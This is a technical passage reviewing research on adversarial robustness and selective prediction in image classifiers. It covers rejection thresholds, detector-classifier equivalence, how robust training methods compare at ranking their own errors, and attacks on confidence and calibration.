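Chen and colleagues got better results with a score based on distance. Their method runs ten steps of PGD on each incoming image, within 1.4/255, and rejects the image if the prediction changes, which amounts to a threshold on the robust radius. With a confidence threshold, an adversarially trained network and a TRADES network each had a failure rate of 50.0%. The radius threshold reduced this to 43.3% and 42.9% respectively while rejecting the same share of correct predictions. On clean images the radius beat softmax only on some datasets, so the evidence for it seems stronger on attacked images.

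The gain comes from geometry: to get a wrong prediction accepted, an attacker has to move the image across the decision boundary and then at least 1.4/255 beyond it. With a budget of 8/255, this is possible only for images within 6.6/255 of the boundary. If the system rejected everything within 4/255 of the boundary, an attacker with the same budget could succeed only on images within 4/255 of it. A classifier that is robust at $\epsilon/2$ therefore yields a detector that is robust at $\epsilon$. The drawback is that the system also rejects clean images close to the boundary.

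Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved this and also the converse, which is an objection to much of the work on rejection. Take a detector that accepts a clean image $x$ with the right label and, for every perturbed image within $\epsilon$ of $x$, either gives the right label or rejects. From it one can build a classifier that is right on every image $\hat{x}$ within $\epsilon/2$ of $x$:

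1. Run the detector on $\hat{x}$. If it accepts, output its label.
2. If it rejects, search within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for any image that the detector accepts, and output the label of that image.

The search always succeeds because the clean image $x$ is within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$. Any image it finds is within $\epsilon/2 + \epsilon/2 = \epsilon$ of $x$, where the detector accepts only the correct label.

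For a deep network, the search in the second step is intractable, so this isn't a practical way to build classifiers, but it requires no extra training data. Tramèr argues that a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power, so a detector is suspect if it implies a classifier far better than any known one. He checked 14 published detectors and found that 12 implied such a classifier. One had a reported robust accuracy of 75% on CIFAR-10 against $L_2$ perturbations of length 2.9. This implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at length 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Most of the 14 had been tested only against attacks that didn't try to evade the detector.

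The check can miss problems. The CIFAR-10 result of Stutz and colleagues for $L_2$ perturbations of length 2 implies a classifier with somewhat less than 48% accuracy at length 1. This is in line with existing classifiers, since Tramèr lists some with 66% accuracy at length 0.85 and 36% at 1.35. The $L_\infty$ result of Stutz and colleagues passes the check just as easily, but stronger attacks considerably lowered the defence's success rate.

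The factor of two matters more than Tramèr suggests when he concludes that a rejection option doesn't help robustness much. The best CIFAR-10 classifier in his comparison had 79% robust accuracy at 4/255 and 59% at 10/255, so doubling the budget at the same accuracy would be a substantial gain. His result also leaves open whether efficient detectors exist where efficient classifiers don't, since the classifier it constructs is inefficient. It doesn't contradict the theorem of Pang and colleagues, though it suggests that their condition on $A$ will be hard to meet under attack. Nor does it show how well any score ranks ordinary errors when there is no attack, because in Tramèr's definition a detector fails on a misclassified clean image whether it rejects the image or not.

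In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) train a second score against attackers who know about it. They leave a normally trained classifier unchanged and train a copy of it, the verifier, on perturbed images that fool both the classifier and the copy. The system rejects an image when the verifier gives a low probability to the classifier's predicted class, with thresholds that reject about 5% of clean images.

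On CIFAR-10, the system accepted 57% of the adversarial images that fooled the classifier at 8/255. It accepted 99% when the score was the classifier's own softmax confidence. Nearly all of the improvement came from training the verifier on attacks, since the system accepted 99.8% with a verifier that lacked this training. The system accepted 96% under $L_2$ perturbations of length up to 3, which were not in the verifier's training.

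The 99% is a weak baseline because it comes from a network with no adversarial training. The adversarially trained network that Chen and colleagues tested with a plain confidence threshold failed on 50% of images at the same budget, so the verifier probably offers no better protection, although the two groups used different attacks. The advantage of using the verifier is higher accuracy on clean images, because the normal classifier still makes the predictions. It classifies 93.0% of clean images correctly, compared with only 85.7% for the verifier, which is adversarially trained.

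## Whether more robust models rank their errors better

After Grabinski and colleagues had compared robust networks with normal ones, Sournac and colleagues compared robust networks with each other in July 2026. They found that the training methods with the highest robust accuracy don't produce the scores that best separate errors from correct predictions. Ordinary adversarial training was one of the less robust methods in the comparison, but it ranked errors on clean images better than the other established methods.

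### Six methods on the same networks

Sournac and colleagues trained two networks, WRN-34-10 and the smaller PreActResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at the usual budget of 8/255. They used four kinds of data augmentation, for 16 settings in total, and three random seeds in each setting. The augmentations were a basic one, Cutout (which masks part of each image), AutoAugment (which applies learned combinations of changes) and AugMix (which blends several altered copies of an image). They tested every network on clean images, images attacked with AutoAttack and images with 15 types of corruption.

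They compared six established methods:

- AT, the ordinary adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues.
- TRADES.
- AT-AWP and TRADES-AWP, which add adversarial weight perturbation. During training, this shifts the network's weights as well as the pixels in the direction that raises the loss, so that the network settles where small changes to the weights matter little.
- IKL-AT, which resembles TRADES but uses a modified Kullback-Leibler divergence.
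- TRADES-EMFF, which combines evidence from several sets of the network's features. They tested it only on the WRN-34-10.

For these methods, the rejection score is the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which ranks inputs in roughly the reverse order of softmax confidence. The next table shows the CIFAR-10 results for the WRN-34-10 with basic augmentation.

| Method | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, AutoAttack | AUROC, clean | AUROC, AutoAttack | AUROC, PGD (20 steps) |
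|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 85.1% | 51.6% | 0.868 | 0.975 | 0.777 |
| AT-AWP | 85.3% | 53.6% | 0.851 | 0.966 | 0.766 |
| TRADES | 84.5% | 52.9% | 0.799 | 0.930 | 0.776 |
| TRADES-AWP | 84.9% | 55.9% | 0.810 | 0.939 | 0.782 |
| IKL-AT | 85.0% | 56.2% | 0.814 | 0.932 | 0.776 |
| TRADES-EMFF | 85.0% | 50.4% | 0.801 | 0.932 | 0.765 |

Clean accuracy is nearly the same for all six methods, so their clean AUROCs are easy to compare. AT has the highest, 0.868, although only TRADES-EMFF is less robust. IKL-AT, the most robust, has an AUROC of 0.814. Across the six methods, the correlation between robust accuracy and AUROC is −0.16 on clean images and −0.24 under AutoAttack. These results don't support a positive relationship, though six points are too few to establish a negative one.

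The other settings show the same pattern, with AT having the highest clean AUROC of the established methods in all 16. On CIFAR-100, for example, with the same network and augmentation, AT reached 0.828, compared with 0.754 for TRADES. These differences are much larger than the standard deviation across seeds, which on CIFAR-10 was 0.007 for AT and 0.003 for TRADES.

The cleanest test is to compare AT with AT-AWP, because weight perturbation changes little else. It raised accuracy under AutoAttack in 13 of the 16 settings and lowered clean AUROC in all 16. Clean AUROC fell by 0.01 to 0.02 in most settings for the larger network and by up to 0.04 for the smaller one. For TRADES, weight perturbation had a mixed effect on clean ranking.

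The methods' AUROC varies more with the kind of loss they use than with their robustness. AT and AT-AWP train on the attacked image with its true label. The other four use TRADES-style losses, which include a penalty that ignores the label. Altinisik and colleagues objected that such penalties reinforce wrong predictions along with right ones, which would be expected to lower AUROC. Sournac and colleagues don't test this explanation, and a method of their own, described below, ranks errors fairly well with a similar penalty.

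The budget also affects ranking. In a second set of CIFAR-10 experiments, Sournac and colleagues trained the WRN-34-10 against $L_2$ perturbations of length 128/255, a much smaller budget. With basic augmentation, the clean AUROC was 0.05 to 0.07 higher than in the first set for every method. AT reached 0.914, not far below the 0.933 that Grabinski and colleagues measured for a normal WRN-28-10. The norm also changed, so the smaller budget may not account for all of the improvement.

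### The two parts of AUGRC

Sournac and colleagues use AUGRC as their main measure. A short derivation shows in what proportion it mixes accuracy and ranking.

As coverage rises from 0 to 1, the system accepts a given error from the moment coverage reaches its rank. Averaged over all levels of coverage, the error therefore counts in proportion to the share of inputs that score below it. So if $X$ and $X'$ are two inputs drawn at random, and $g$ is the score,

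$$\mathrm{AUGRC} = P\big(X \text{ is wrong and } g(X) > g(X')\big)$$

Let $a$ be the accuracy and $e = 1 - a$ the error rate. The first input is wrong with probability $e$. With probability $a$ the second is correct, and then the error scores higher with probability $1 - \mathrm{AUROC}$. With probability $e$ the second is also wrong, and then each of the two is equally likely to score higher. This gives

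$$\mathrm{AUGRC} = \underbrace{(1-\mathrm{AUROC})\,a\,e}_{\text{ranking}} + \underbrace{\tfrac12 e^2}_{\text{floor}}$$

which is the formula given earlier, split into its two parts. The floor is what remains when every error ranks below every correct prediction. A system can't avoid it, because at full coverage it has to accept all its errors. Random scores give $e/2$, as Traub and colleagues note. In the made-up example at the start, Model A is at that value (0.10) and Model B is at the floor (0.02).

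The formula reproduces the published results. On clean images, AT has an error rate of 14.89%, so the ranking part is $0.1322 \times 0.8511 \times 0.1489 = 0.0168$ and the floor is 0.0111. They sum to 0.0278, compared with the 0.0279 that Sournac and colleagues report. Under AutoAttack, the error rate is 48.37%, the ranking part is 0.0063 and the floor is 0.1170.

| Method | AUGRC × 100, clean | Ranking part | AUGRC × 100, AutoAttack | Ranking part |
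|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 2.79 | 1.68 | 12.32 | 0.63 |
| AT-AWP | 2.96 | 1.87 | 11.64 | 0.86 |
| TRADES | 3.83 | 2.63 | 12.82 | 1.74 |
| TRADES-AWP | 3.58 | 2.43 | 11.26 | 1.51 |
| IKL-AT | 3.48 | 2.36 | 11.27 | 1.67 |
| TRADES-EMFF | 3.67 | 2.54 | 14.03 | 1.70 |

On clean images, ranking accounts for 60% to 69% of AUGRC, so differences between methods with similar accuracy mostly reflect how well they rank their errors. TRADES accepts 37% more errors than AT, averaged over all levels of coverage, although its accuracy is only 0.6 percentage points lower. Under AutoAttack, ranking accounts for 5% to 15% of AUGRC and the rest is half the squared error rate, so AUGRC mostly reflects robust accuracy.

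In Sournac and colleagues' results with basic augmentation, TRADES-AWP and IKL-AT have the lowest (best) attacked AUGRC of the six, although the paper describes them as comparatively weak on this measure despite their high robust accuracy. They rank errors under attack worse than AT does, but their higher accuracy lowers the floor by about 2 points, which more than offsets the worse ranking.

Their broader finding still holds. Averaged over the four augmentations and over clean and attacked images, IKL-AT has higher accuracy than AT (69.9% against 68.1%) but a slightly worse AUGRC (8.00 against 7.85), so its poorer ranking of errors outweighs its gain in accuracy. TRADES-AWP is slightly better than AT on both measures, with 70.3% and 7.68. A user who wants few undetected errors could reasonably prefer it to AT if half the images are attacked. On clean images alone, AT is the better choice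 for most augmentations in this benchmark.

### Why AUROC rises under AutoAttack

Every method in the first table has a higher AUROC under AutoAttack than on clean images. The increase comes from which images AutoAttack changes, and does not show that attacks make errors easier to detect.

*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, which combines four attacks: two versions of PGD that need no tuning, FAB and the Square attack. Some classifiers withstand one or more of these attacks, and attacks with similar success rates often succeed on different images. AutoAttack therefore counts the classifier as failing on an image if any of the four succeeds. This is sensible for measuring robust accuracy, which depends only on whether some perturbation within the budget causes a misclassification.

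AutoAttack starts with a copy of the original images and attacks only those that the network still classifies correctly, so once one attack succeeds on an image, the later ones skip it. The images then used to compute AUROC fall into three groups, and PGD treats two of them differently from AutoAttack.

| Image | AutoAttack | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassified before the attack | Unchanged | Perturbed, usually further into the wrong region |
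| Correct before, wrong after | Perturbed | Perturbed |
| Correct before and after | Unchanged | Perturbed, usually with a loss of confidence |

Suppose a network recognises a ship with a confidence of 0.9, and the strongest perturbation within the budget lowers this to 0.5 without changing the label. PGD returns the perturbed image at 0.5, where the correct prediction is hard to tell from an error, whereas AutoAttack returns the original image at 0.9. The predictions that remain correct after AutoAttack are also the ones that were hardest to attack, and these tend to have high confidence before the attack. None of the four attacks in AutoAttack is designed to make the network confident in a wrong label, and FAB leaves the image close to the decision boundary.

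The published figures for AT put limits on both effects. Its error rate is 14.89% on clean images and 48.37% under AutoAttack, so about 31% of the errors under attack are old ones, on images it already misclassified, and 69% are new. The AUROC of 0.975 is the weighted average of how often the surviving correct predictions outrank old errors and how often they outrank new ones. Even if every wrongly ordered pair involved an old error, the survivors would outrank old errors in 91.8% of pairs. On clean images, correct predictions outrank the same errors in only 86.8% of pairs. The errors haven't changed, so the improvement comes entirely from removing the correct predictions that were easy to attack. By the same reasoning, survivors outrank new errors in at least 96.3% of pairs.

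Under twenty steps of PGD, AT's AUROC is 0.777, well below its clean value. AT is more accurate under PGD than under AutoAttack (54.7% against 51.6%), but its AUGRC is worse (15.8 against 12.3) because the ranking part grows from 0.6 to 5.5. PGD is therefore a much harder test of ranking than AutoAttack, even though it reduces accuracy less. An attack aimed at the confidence itself could do more damage than either.

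AT also loses its lead under PGD. The six AUROCs lie between 0.765 and 0.782, so no established method ranks errors much better than another on these images. With AutoAugment, AT does notably poorly, with an AUROC of 0.698. Its accuracy in that setting is 59.4% under PGD and 50.7% under AutoAttack. This unusually large gap suggests that PGD failed on many images for reasons other than the model's robustness.

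A high AUROC doesn't guarantee many usable predictions either. Sournac and colleagues measured how much coverage each method allows under AutoAttack if at most 5% of the accepted predictions may be wrong. With AugMix, the coverage was 0.26 for TRADES-AWP, 0.23 for IKL-AT and 0.18 for TRADES-EMFF. Given their accuracies in that setting, a perfect ranking would allow 0.55, 0.58 and 0.53 respectively. All three have an AUROC above 0.9 there, but coverage under a strict error limit depends on the few errors at the top of the ranking. TRADES-AWP's 0.26 may be imprecise, because its robust accuracy with AugMix had a standard deviation of 3 percentage points over the three seeds.

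Sournac and colleagues interpret the low coverage as a sign of overconfident mistakes under attack, but many of those mistakes probably don't come from the attack. Images that the network already misclassifies when clean keep their original scores under AutoAttack, and some of these errors are confident. At a coverage of 0.26 and a 5% error rate, the accepted errors are only 1.3% of all images, while TRADES-AWP misclassifies about 15% before any attack.

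### Evidential adversarial training

The remedy that Sournac and colleagues propose, evidential adversarial training (EV-AT), changes what the network outputs. For each class $k$ the network produces an amount of evidence, which can't be negative, and adds 1 to get a parameter $\alpha_k$. The parameters define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over lists of class probabilities. The predicted probabilities are its mean, and the total $S$ measures how tightly it concentrates around that mean:

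$$\bar{p}_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{S}, \qquad S = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k$$

With ten classes and no evidence, every $\alpha_k$ is 1 and every probability is 0.1. Evidence of 9 for "ship" alone raises its probability to $10/19 = 0.53$, and evidence of 90 raises it to 0.91. Doubling all the parameters leaves the probabilities unchanged but makes the distribution more concentrated. The variance of each class probability is at most $1/(4(S+1))$.

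Training minimises a loss on the clean image plus a penalty for changes under attack:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{EV}}(\alpha(x), y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} D\big(\log \alpha(x),\, \log \alpha(x+\delta)\big)$$

The first term is the cross-entropy averaged over the Dirichlet distribution, plus a small regularisation term that grows during training. For a Dirichlet distribution, the average of $-\log p_y$ equals $\psi(S) - \psi(\alpha_y)$, where $\psi$ is the digamma function (close to a logarithm for large values), so training rewards evidence for the true class relative to the total. The second term penalises the change in the logarithms of the parameters under the perturbation that changes them most. $D$ is the modified divergence from IKL-AT. As in TRADES, the penalty does not use the label. EV-AT also includes weight perturbation.

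Logarithms make the penalty depend on relative changes. An attack might lower one class's parameter from 91 to 81, a difference of 10, and raise another's from 1 to 2, a difference of only 1 that doubles the parameter. On a logarithmic scale, the changes are 0.12 and 0.69.

Sournac and colleagues prove that this kind of alignment keeps the probabilities stable. If no $\log \alpha_k$ changes by more than $\rho$, each parameter and their total change by a factor of at most $e^{\rho}$, so each probability changes by a factor of at most $e^{2\rho}$. With $\rho = 0.1$, a probability of 0.8 stays between 0.65 and 0.98. They then bound the change in entropy. If the attack moves a share $\delta$ of the total probability between classes, the entropy changes by at most

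$$\delta \log(K-1) - \delta\log\delta - (1-\delta)\log(1-\delta)$$

The decision to accept or reject an image therefore stays the same if the image's entropy differs from the threshold by more than this bound. The bound is loose; for ten classes and $\delta = 0.05$ it is 0.31, and the largest possible entropy is 2.30.

The proofs are correct, but a stable decision can still be a bad one. If the system accepts a wrong prediction on the clean image, stability means that it also accepts the wrong prediction under attack. The proofs also assume that the condition on $\rho$ holds for each new image, while training only lowers the penalty on average over the training images. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether EV-AT ranks errors better.

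### How much of the gain is ranking

With basic augmentation, EV-AT has the lowest AUGRC of all seven methods on CIFAR-10, 2.20 on clean images and 10.70 under AutoAttack. It correctly classifies 88.2% of clean images, three percentage points more than AT, and 55.4% of attacked images. Its reported AUROCs are 0.857 on clean images and 0.970 under attack, which match the values calculated with the formula. AT's are slightly higher, at 0.868 and 0.975.

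One can separate the two sources of the gain by replacing the other method's accuracy in the formula with EV-AT's, and then doing the same with the AUROC.

| EV-AT compared with | Images | Change in AUGRC × 100 | From accuracy | From AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | Clean | −0.59 | −0.70 | +0.11 |
| AT | AutoAttack | −1.62 | −1.75 | +0.13 |
| IKL-AT | Clean | −1.28 | −0.84 | −0.44 |
| IKL-AT | AutoAttack | −0.57 | +0.36 | −0.93 |

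The method's gain over AT comes entirely from accuracy, and its ranking is slightly worse. Better ranking provides a third of its gain over IKL-AT on clean images. Under attack, better ranking provides more than the whole gain, because it also offsets the method's lower accuracy. The comparison with IKL-AT is a fairer test of the evidential part of the method, because both use the same learning rate schedule, weight perturbation and divergence, while AT uses a different schedule and no weight perturbation.

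The supplementary results confirm this for other settings. AT has a higher clean AUROC than EV-AT in 14 of the 16 settings, all except the two in which the larger network is trained with AutoAugment. EV-AT doesn't always have the best AUGRC either (lower is better). With the PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, AT has a lower AUGRC than EV-AT, averaged over clean and attacked images, with both Cutout (8.84 against 8.93) and AutoAugment (8.69 against 8.90). With the larger network and basic augmentation on CIFAR-100, IKL-AT has a lower average than EV-AT (17.52 against 18.02).

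Part of EV-AT's ranking also comes from the score it uses. In a supplementary test, Sournac and colleagues rank every method's predictions by entropy. The six established methods' results do not change and only EV-AT's get worse, so its main results must use a different score, even though the proofs concern entropy. With Cutout, its clean AUGRC rises from 2.64 to 2.85, and the formula then implies an AUROC of about 0.81 instead of 0.83. This is level with TRADES, clearly below AT's 0.86 and above IKL-AT's 0.77.

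The same test gives a different result under PGD. With its own score, EV-AT has the highest AUROC of the seven methods after a hundred steps, 0.793 with Cutout, compared with 0.777 for AT. With entropy, its AUROC falls to about 0.78, no better than AT's. It still has the lowest average AUGRC over clean and attacked images (7.99, with TRADES-AWP next at 8.49), which again reflects its accuracy. Sournac and colleagues conclude from this test that the gains come from what the network has learned rather than the scoring rule. Their conclusion holds for accuracy and for the advantage over IKL-AT, but not for EV-AT's advantage over AT in ranking errors under PGD.

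Ablations on CIFAR-10 with AugMix show which components affect ranking. The full method has an AUROC of 0.836 on clean images and 0.959 under AutoAttack.

| Version of EV-AT | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, AutoAttack | AUROC, clean | AUROC, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 86.9% | 56.2% | 0.836 | 0.959 |
| Ordinary cross-entropy as the clean loss | 83.9% | 55.2% | 0.799 | 0.931 |
| No weight perturbation | 87.0% | 50.0% | 0.838 | 0.951 |
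| Attack that raises the cross-entropy | 87.6% | 54.9% | 0.869 | 0.984 |
| Penalty on the parameters, not their logarithms | 81.7% | 53.0% | 0.705 | 0.865 |
| Penalty on the probabilities | 91.7% | 37.6% | 0.884 | 0.993 |

Replacing the evidential loss with ordinary cross-entropy lowers clean AUROC by 0.037 and accuracy by three percentage points. Weight perturbation raises robust accuracy by six points but has almost no effect on how well the model ranks its errors on clean images.

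One ablated version of the method trains against perturbations that raise the cross-entropy with the true label, as AT does. Its robust accuracy is 1.3 points lower than the full method's, but it ranks errors better on both clean and attacked images, with an average AUGRC of 6.38 compared with 6.67 (lower is better). Its clean AUROC of 0.869 also exceeds the 0.846 that AT reaches with AugMix. Training against attacks that use the true label may therefore be part of why AT ranks errors well, although a single ablation is weak evidence.

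The last row shows how little can be learned from an attacked AUROC alone. That version misclassifies 62% of the attacked images, far more than any other in the table, yet its AUROC is nearly perfect at 0.993. Its attacked AUGRC is 19.6, just above the floor of 19.5.

In one ablation, Sournac and colleagues remove the penalty for changes under attack. Accuracy under AutoAttack falls to 1%, as expected of a network that never trains on attacked images. But accuracy on clean images also falls, to 39%, even though the remaining loss is an ordinary training loss that should produce an accurate network. Something else probably went wrong in that run, so it isn't good evidence for their explanation that alignment prevents the network's evidence from becoming inconsistent.

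Sournac and colleagues' largest test uses a PreActResNet-18 on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. With Cutout, EV-AT reaches 54.2% accuracy on clean images and IKL-AT 51.1%. They report only accuracy and AUGRC for this test, but the formula gives clean AUROCs of 0.80 for EV-AT and 0.76 for IKL-AT. EV-AT's clean AUGRC is 2.4 points lower, with about three fifths of the difference due to higher accuracy and the rest to better ranking. The test did not include AT, the method that ranked clean errors best on the smaller datasets. They name larger networks and datasets as the immediate next step.

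## Whether confidence stays reliable when it is the target of an attack

An attacker can leave the predicted label alone and change only the confidence, raising it on wrong predictions and lowering it on correct ones. A system that rejects low-confidence predictions would then act on the errors and pass correct predictions to a person. Measuring accuracy, including robust accuracy, wouldn't reveal this damage because the predicted labels stay the same.

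Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) introduced this kind of attack in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*. They give the example of a lender that approves only the applicants its model most confidently expects to repay. An attacker who wanted to bankrupt the lender could make the model most confident of repayment by applicants who will default. The attacker has to know which predictions are wrong, which makes large-scale attacks harder.

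Such an attack needs smaller perturbations than one that changes labels, because it only has to move predictions relative to each other. The two-class linear classifier described earlier shows how much smaller. Take a correct prediction with robust radius $r_c$ and a wrong one with a smaller radius $r_w$. With a budget of $\epsilon$, the attacker can move the first towards the boundary by $\epsilon$ and the second away from it by $\epsilon$. The wrong prediction then has the higher confidence if

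$$r_c - r_w < 2\epsilon$$

At a budget of 8/255, a correct prediction with a radius of 20/255 counts as robust. A wrong prediction with a radius of 6/255 can still overtake it, because the two radii differ by 14/255, which is less than twice the budget (16/255).

By this condition, adversarial training can make a ranking harder to reverse without making it better at separating correct predictions from wrong ones. In Yan and Weng's small experiment, it left the AUROC unchanged but increased the difference between the median radii of correct and wrong predictions about fourfold. If both networks behaved like linear classifiers, an attacker would need a budget of 0.00036 to reverse the order of the two medians in the standard network and 0.0014 in the adversarially trained one.

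### An almost complete reversal

Galil and El-Yaniv tested this on two versions of EfficientNet-B0, a small ImageNet classifier. One was trained normally and the other with AdvProp, a form of adversarial training. The table gives the AURC of each, multiplied by 1,000, when the attacker has full access to the network.

| Budget | Standard | AdvProp |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 69.1 | 73.4 |
| 0.00005 | 81.0 | 78.5 |
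| 0.0005 | 291.5 | 144.7 |
| 0.005 | 553.3 | 569.9 |

Accuracy stayed at 77.67% for the standard network and 76.56% for the AdvProp one. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the largest budget is about 1.3/255.

The values at 0.005 are close to the worst possible. If every error ranks above every correct prediction, selective risk is 1 until coverage reaches the error rate $e$, and $e/c$ at any higher coverage $c$. The area under that curve is

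$$\mathrm{AURC}_{\max} = e + \int_e^1 \frac{e}{c}\,dc = e\,(1 - \ln e)$$

The AdvProp network has an error rate of 23.44%, so its AURC on the table's scale would be 234 with random confidence scores and at most 574. Its AURC under attack is close to that maximum, which means the attack reversed the confidence ranking almost completely. The same is true of the standard network, whose maximum is 558. AdvProp has the higher AURC at this budget only because it makes more errors.

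Adversarial training reduced the damage from Galil and El-Yaniv's attack at the smaller budgets but made little difference at the largest, although they conclude that it gives "no significant gain in robustness" to the attack. At 0.0005, the attack raised AURC by 71 in the AdvProp network and by 222 in the standard one, a reduction of about two thirds. An attacker without access to the network did less than half as much damage to the AdvProp network as to the standard one at 0.005, but nearly the same damage to both at 0.05. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest that adversarial training helps little because it concentrates on images that cross the decision boundary, which takes relatively large perturbations. They propose training on smaller perturbations or on attacks against confidence.

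### Four attacks on calibration

*Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) measured how much four attacks damage calibration. Each attack changes the model's confidence in a different way but keeps the predicted label. The table shows the results for a ResNet-50 with 88.1% accuracy on CIFAR-100, at a perturbation budget of 0.05 (about 13/255).

| Attack | Aim | ECE | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
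| None | | 0.052 | 0.916 |
| Underconfidence | Lower every confidence | 0.540 | 0.465 |
| Overconfidence | Raise every confidence | 0.124 | 0.996 |
| Maximum miscalibration | Lower it on correct predictions, raise it on wrong ones | 0.606 | 0.502 |
| Random confidence | Move each to a random level | 0.558 | 0.514 |

When the overconfidence attack brings mean confidence to 0.996, a threshold of 0.9 rejects hardly any errors. The attack looks mild when measured by ECE because overconfidence can't push ECE above the error rate, which is 12% here. On Caltech-101, a set of object photographs, the same attack even lowered ECE from 0.035 to 0.028.

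Obadinma and colleagues then compared defences against the maximum miscalibration attack. These are the ECEs for a ResNet-50 after the attack. GTSRB is a dataset of German traffic signs.

| Defence | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-101 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.606 | 0.397 | 0.419 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.643 | 0.347 | 0.396 |
| Adversarial training | 0.431 | 0.079 | 0.160 |
| Training on calibration attacks | 0.504 | 0.264 | 0.324 |
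| Compression scaling | 0.218 | 0.065 | 0.097 |

Ordinary adversarial training helped on all three datasets, though it reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 79.0%. Training on calibration attacks, much as Galil and El-Yaniv had proposed, helped less. The comparison isn't fair, because ordinary adversarial training used a budget of 0.1, twice the budget used for training on calibration attacks.

Compression scaling, which Obadinma and colleagues designed, is applied after training and raises low confidences into a narrow high range. It has the lowest ECE in the table, but it can't undo a reversed ranking because it mostly keeps the predictions in the same order of confidence. A model that gave every prediction a confidence of 1 would have an even lower ECE on CIFAR-100, 0.12 under any of these attacks.

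Three robust CIFAR-100 models from *RobustBench* changed least under attack. Their ECEs rose from 0.137 to 0.248, from 0.190 to 0.209 and from 0.185 to 0.214. Obadinma and colleagues consider them unsuitable where calibration matters, because they are badly calibrated before any attack. If the cause is underconfidence, temperature scaling could correct much of this miscalibration, but it would require a temperature below 1, which would also enlarge the changes an attacker can make to the logits.

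### The uncertainty span

*On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* reaches a more favourable conclusion, that existing robust models also resist attacks on confidence without a special defence. Ledda and colleagues measure resistance by the uncertainty span, the range of entropy that an attacker can reach on an image:

$$\mathrm{US}(x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} H\big(p(x+\delta)\big) - \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} H\big(p(x+\delta)\big)$$

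Every attack on confidence moves the entropy to some point in this range, so a small span limits them all.

Resistance to label changes limits how far an attacker can raise a classifier's entropy. With two classes, entropy is highest at the decision boundary, where both probabilities are 0.5, so an attacker who can't move an image to the boundary can't lower the model's confidence to 0.5. The limit is weaker with more classes, since a ten-class model can keep its label at a confidence just above 0.1.

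A network that stops an attack from pushing an image across the decision boundary may still let it move the image further into its region, where entropy is lower. Ledda and colleagues acknowledge this and argue instead from their theorem on lower confidence that robust models start out less confident, so an attacker has to raise confidence more to reach a given level. This protects a user who sets a fixed confidence threshold, but not one who accepts the most confident 80% of predictions, because the correct predictions also start lower and an error only has to overtake them. Lower sensitivity to the pixels is a better reason to expect protection, because it limits movement both toward the boundary and away from it.

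Ledda and colleagues tested 15 CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 and eight ImageNet models at 4/255, all from *RobustBench*. They used a signed version of ECE in which positive values mean underconfidence, although their printed formula has the opposite sign. The table shows their average results.

| Signed calibration error | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Attack that lowers confidence | 0.28 | 0.23 |
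| No attack | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Attack that raises confidence | 0.09 | −0.08 |

Only five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models became overconfident when the attacker raised their confidence. This is partly because the models were underconfident before the attack, although Ledda and colleagues take it as evidence of robustness. The attack improved calibration for most of the CIFAR-10 models.

On ImageNet, attacks that raised confidence moved the signed error by 0.20 on average, and attacks that lowered it moved the error by 0.11. This is consistent with the argument for protection being weaker when the attack raises confidence. However, the attack that lowers confidence could also change predicted labels, and any resulting drop in accuracy would offset part of the drop in confidence in the signed error.

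The mean span ranged from 0.34 to 0.92 on CIFAR-10, where the largest possible entropy is 2.30, and from 1.35 to 2.27 on ImageNet, where it is 6.91. The CIFAR-10 range excludes one model that Ledda and colleagues mark as unreliable because its gradients mislead attacks. They report a slight correlation between robust accuracy and a small span. In their figures for the other 14 CIFAR-10 models, this rank correlation is about 0.44. The rank correlation between a small span and underconfidence on clean images is much stronger, at about 0.84. On ImageNet, both correlations are a little under 0.6.

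A small span may therefore reflect low confidence as much as resistance to attack. The ResNet-18 with the smallest reliable span on CIFAR-10 ranks 12th of the 14 in robust accuracy but is the most underconfident. Dividing any network's logits by a large enough temperature would shrink its span almost to zero without making the ranking of its predictions any harder to reverse.

### Inputs from outside the training classes

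Ledda and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could disguise images that belong to none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. They mixed 8,000 CIFAR-10 test images with 800 outliers, either handwritten digits from MNIST or CIFAR-100 images from ten new classes, and used entropy to tell the two groups apart. The attack raised the network's confidence on the outliers only. AUROC here is the chance that an outlier has higher entropy than a CIFAR-10 image.

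With the CIFAR-100 outliers, six robust networks had AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.84 before the attack. At 8/255, the AUROCs of five networks fell to between 0.64 and 0.68. The AUROC of the sixth, from Xu's group, fell to 0.35, so its entropy was usually lower on outliers than on real CIFAR-10 images. This network also had the largest span. With the digits, AUROCs ranged from 0.60 to 0.94 before the attack and fell by less than 0.1 in every network.

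Ledda's group had earlier reported that, in undefended networks, even a small perturbation can lower an outlier's entropy below that of any normal image. Most of the robust networks did much better, though an AUROC of 0.65 is of little practical use. The test also covers only half of the attack that Galil and El-Yaniv describe. An attacker who also lowered confidence on the CIFAR-10 images would reduce the AUROC further.

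### Why the findings differ

The attack budgets can't explain why AdvProp did so badly when the *RobustBench* models seemed to hold up, because AdvProp was attacked with the smaller budget. Galil and El-Yaniv reversed the ranking with about 1.3/255, while Ledda and colleagues allowed 4/255 on the same dataset.

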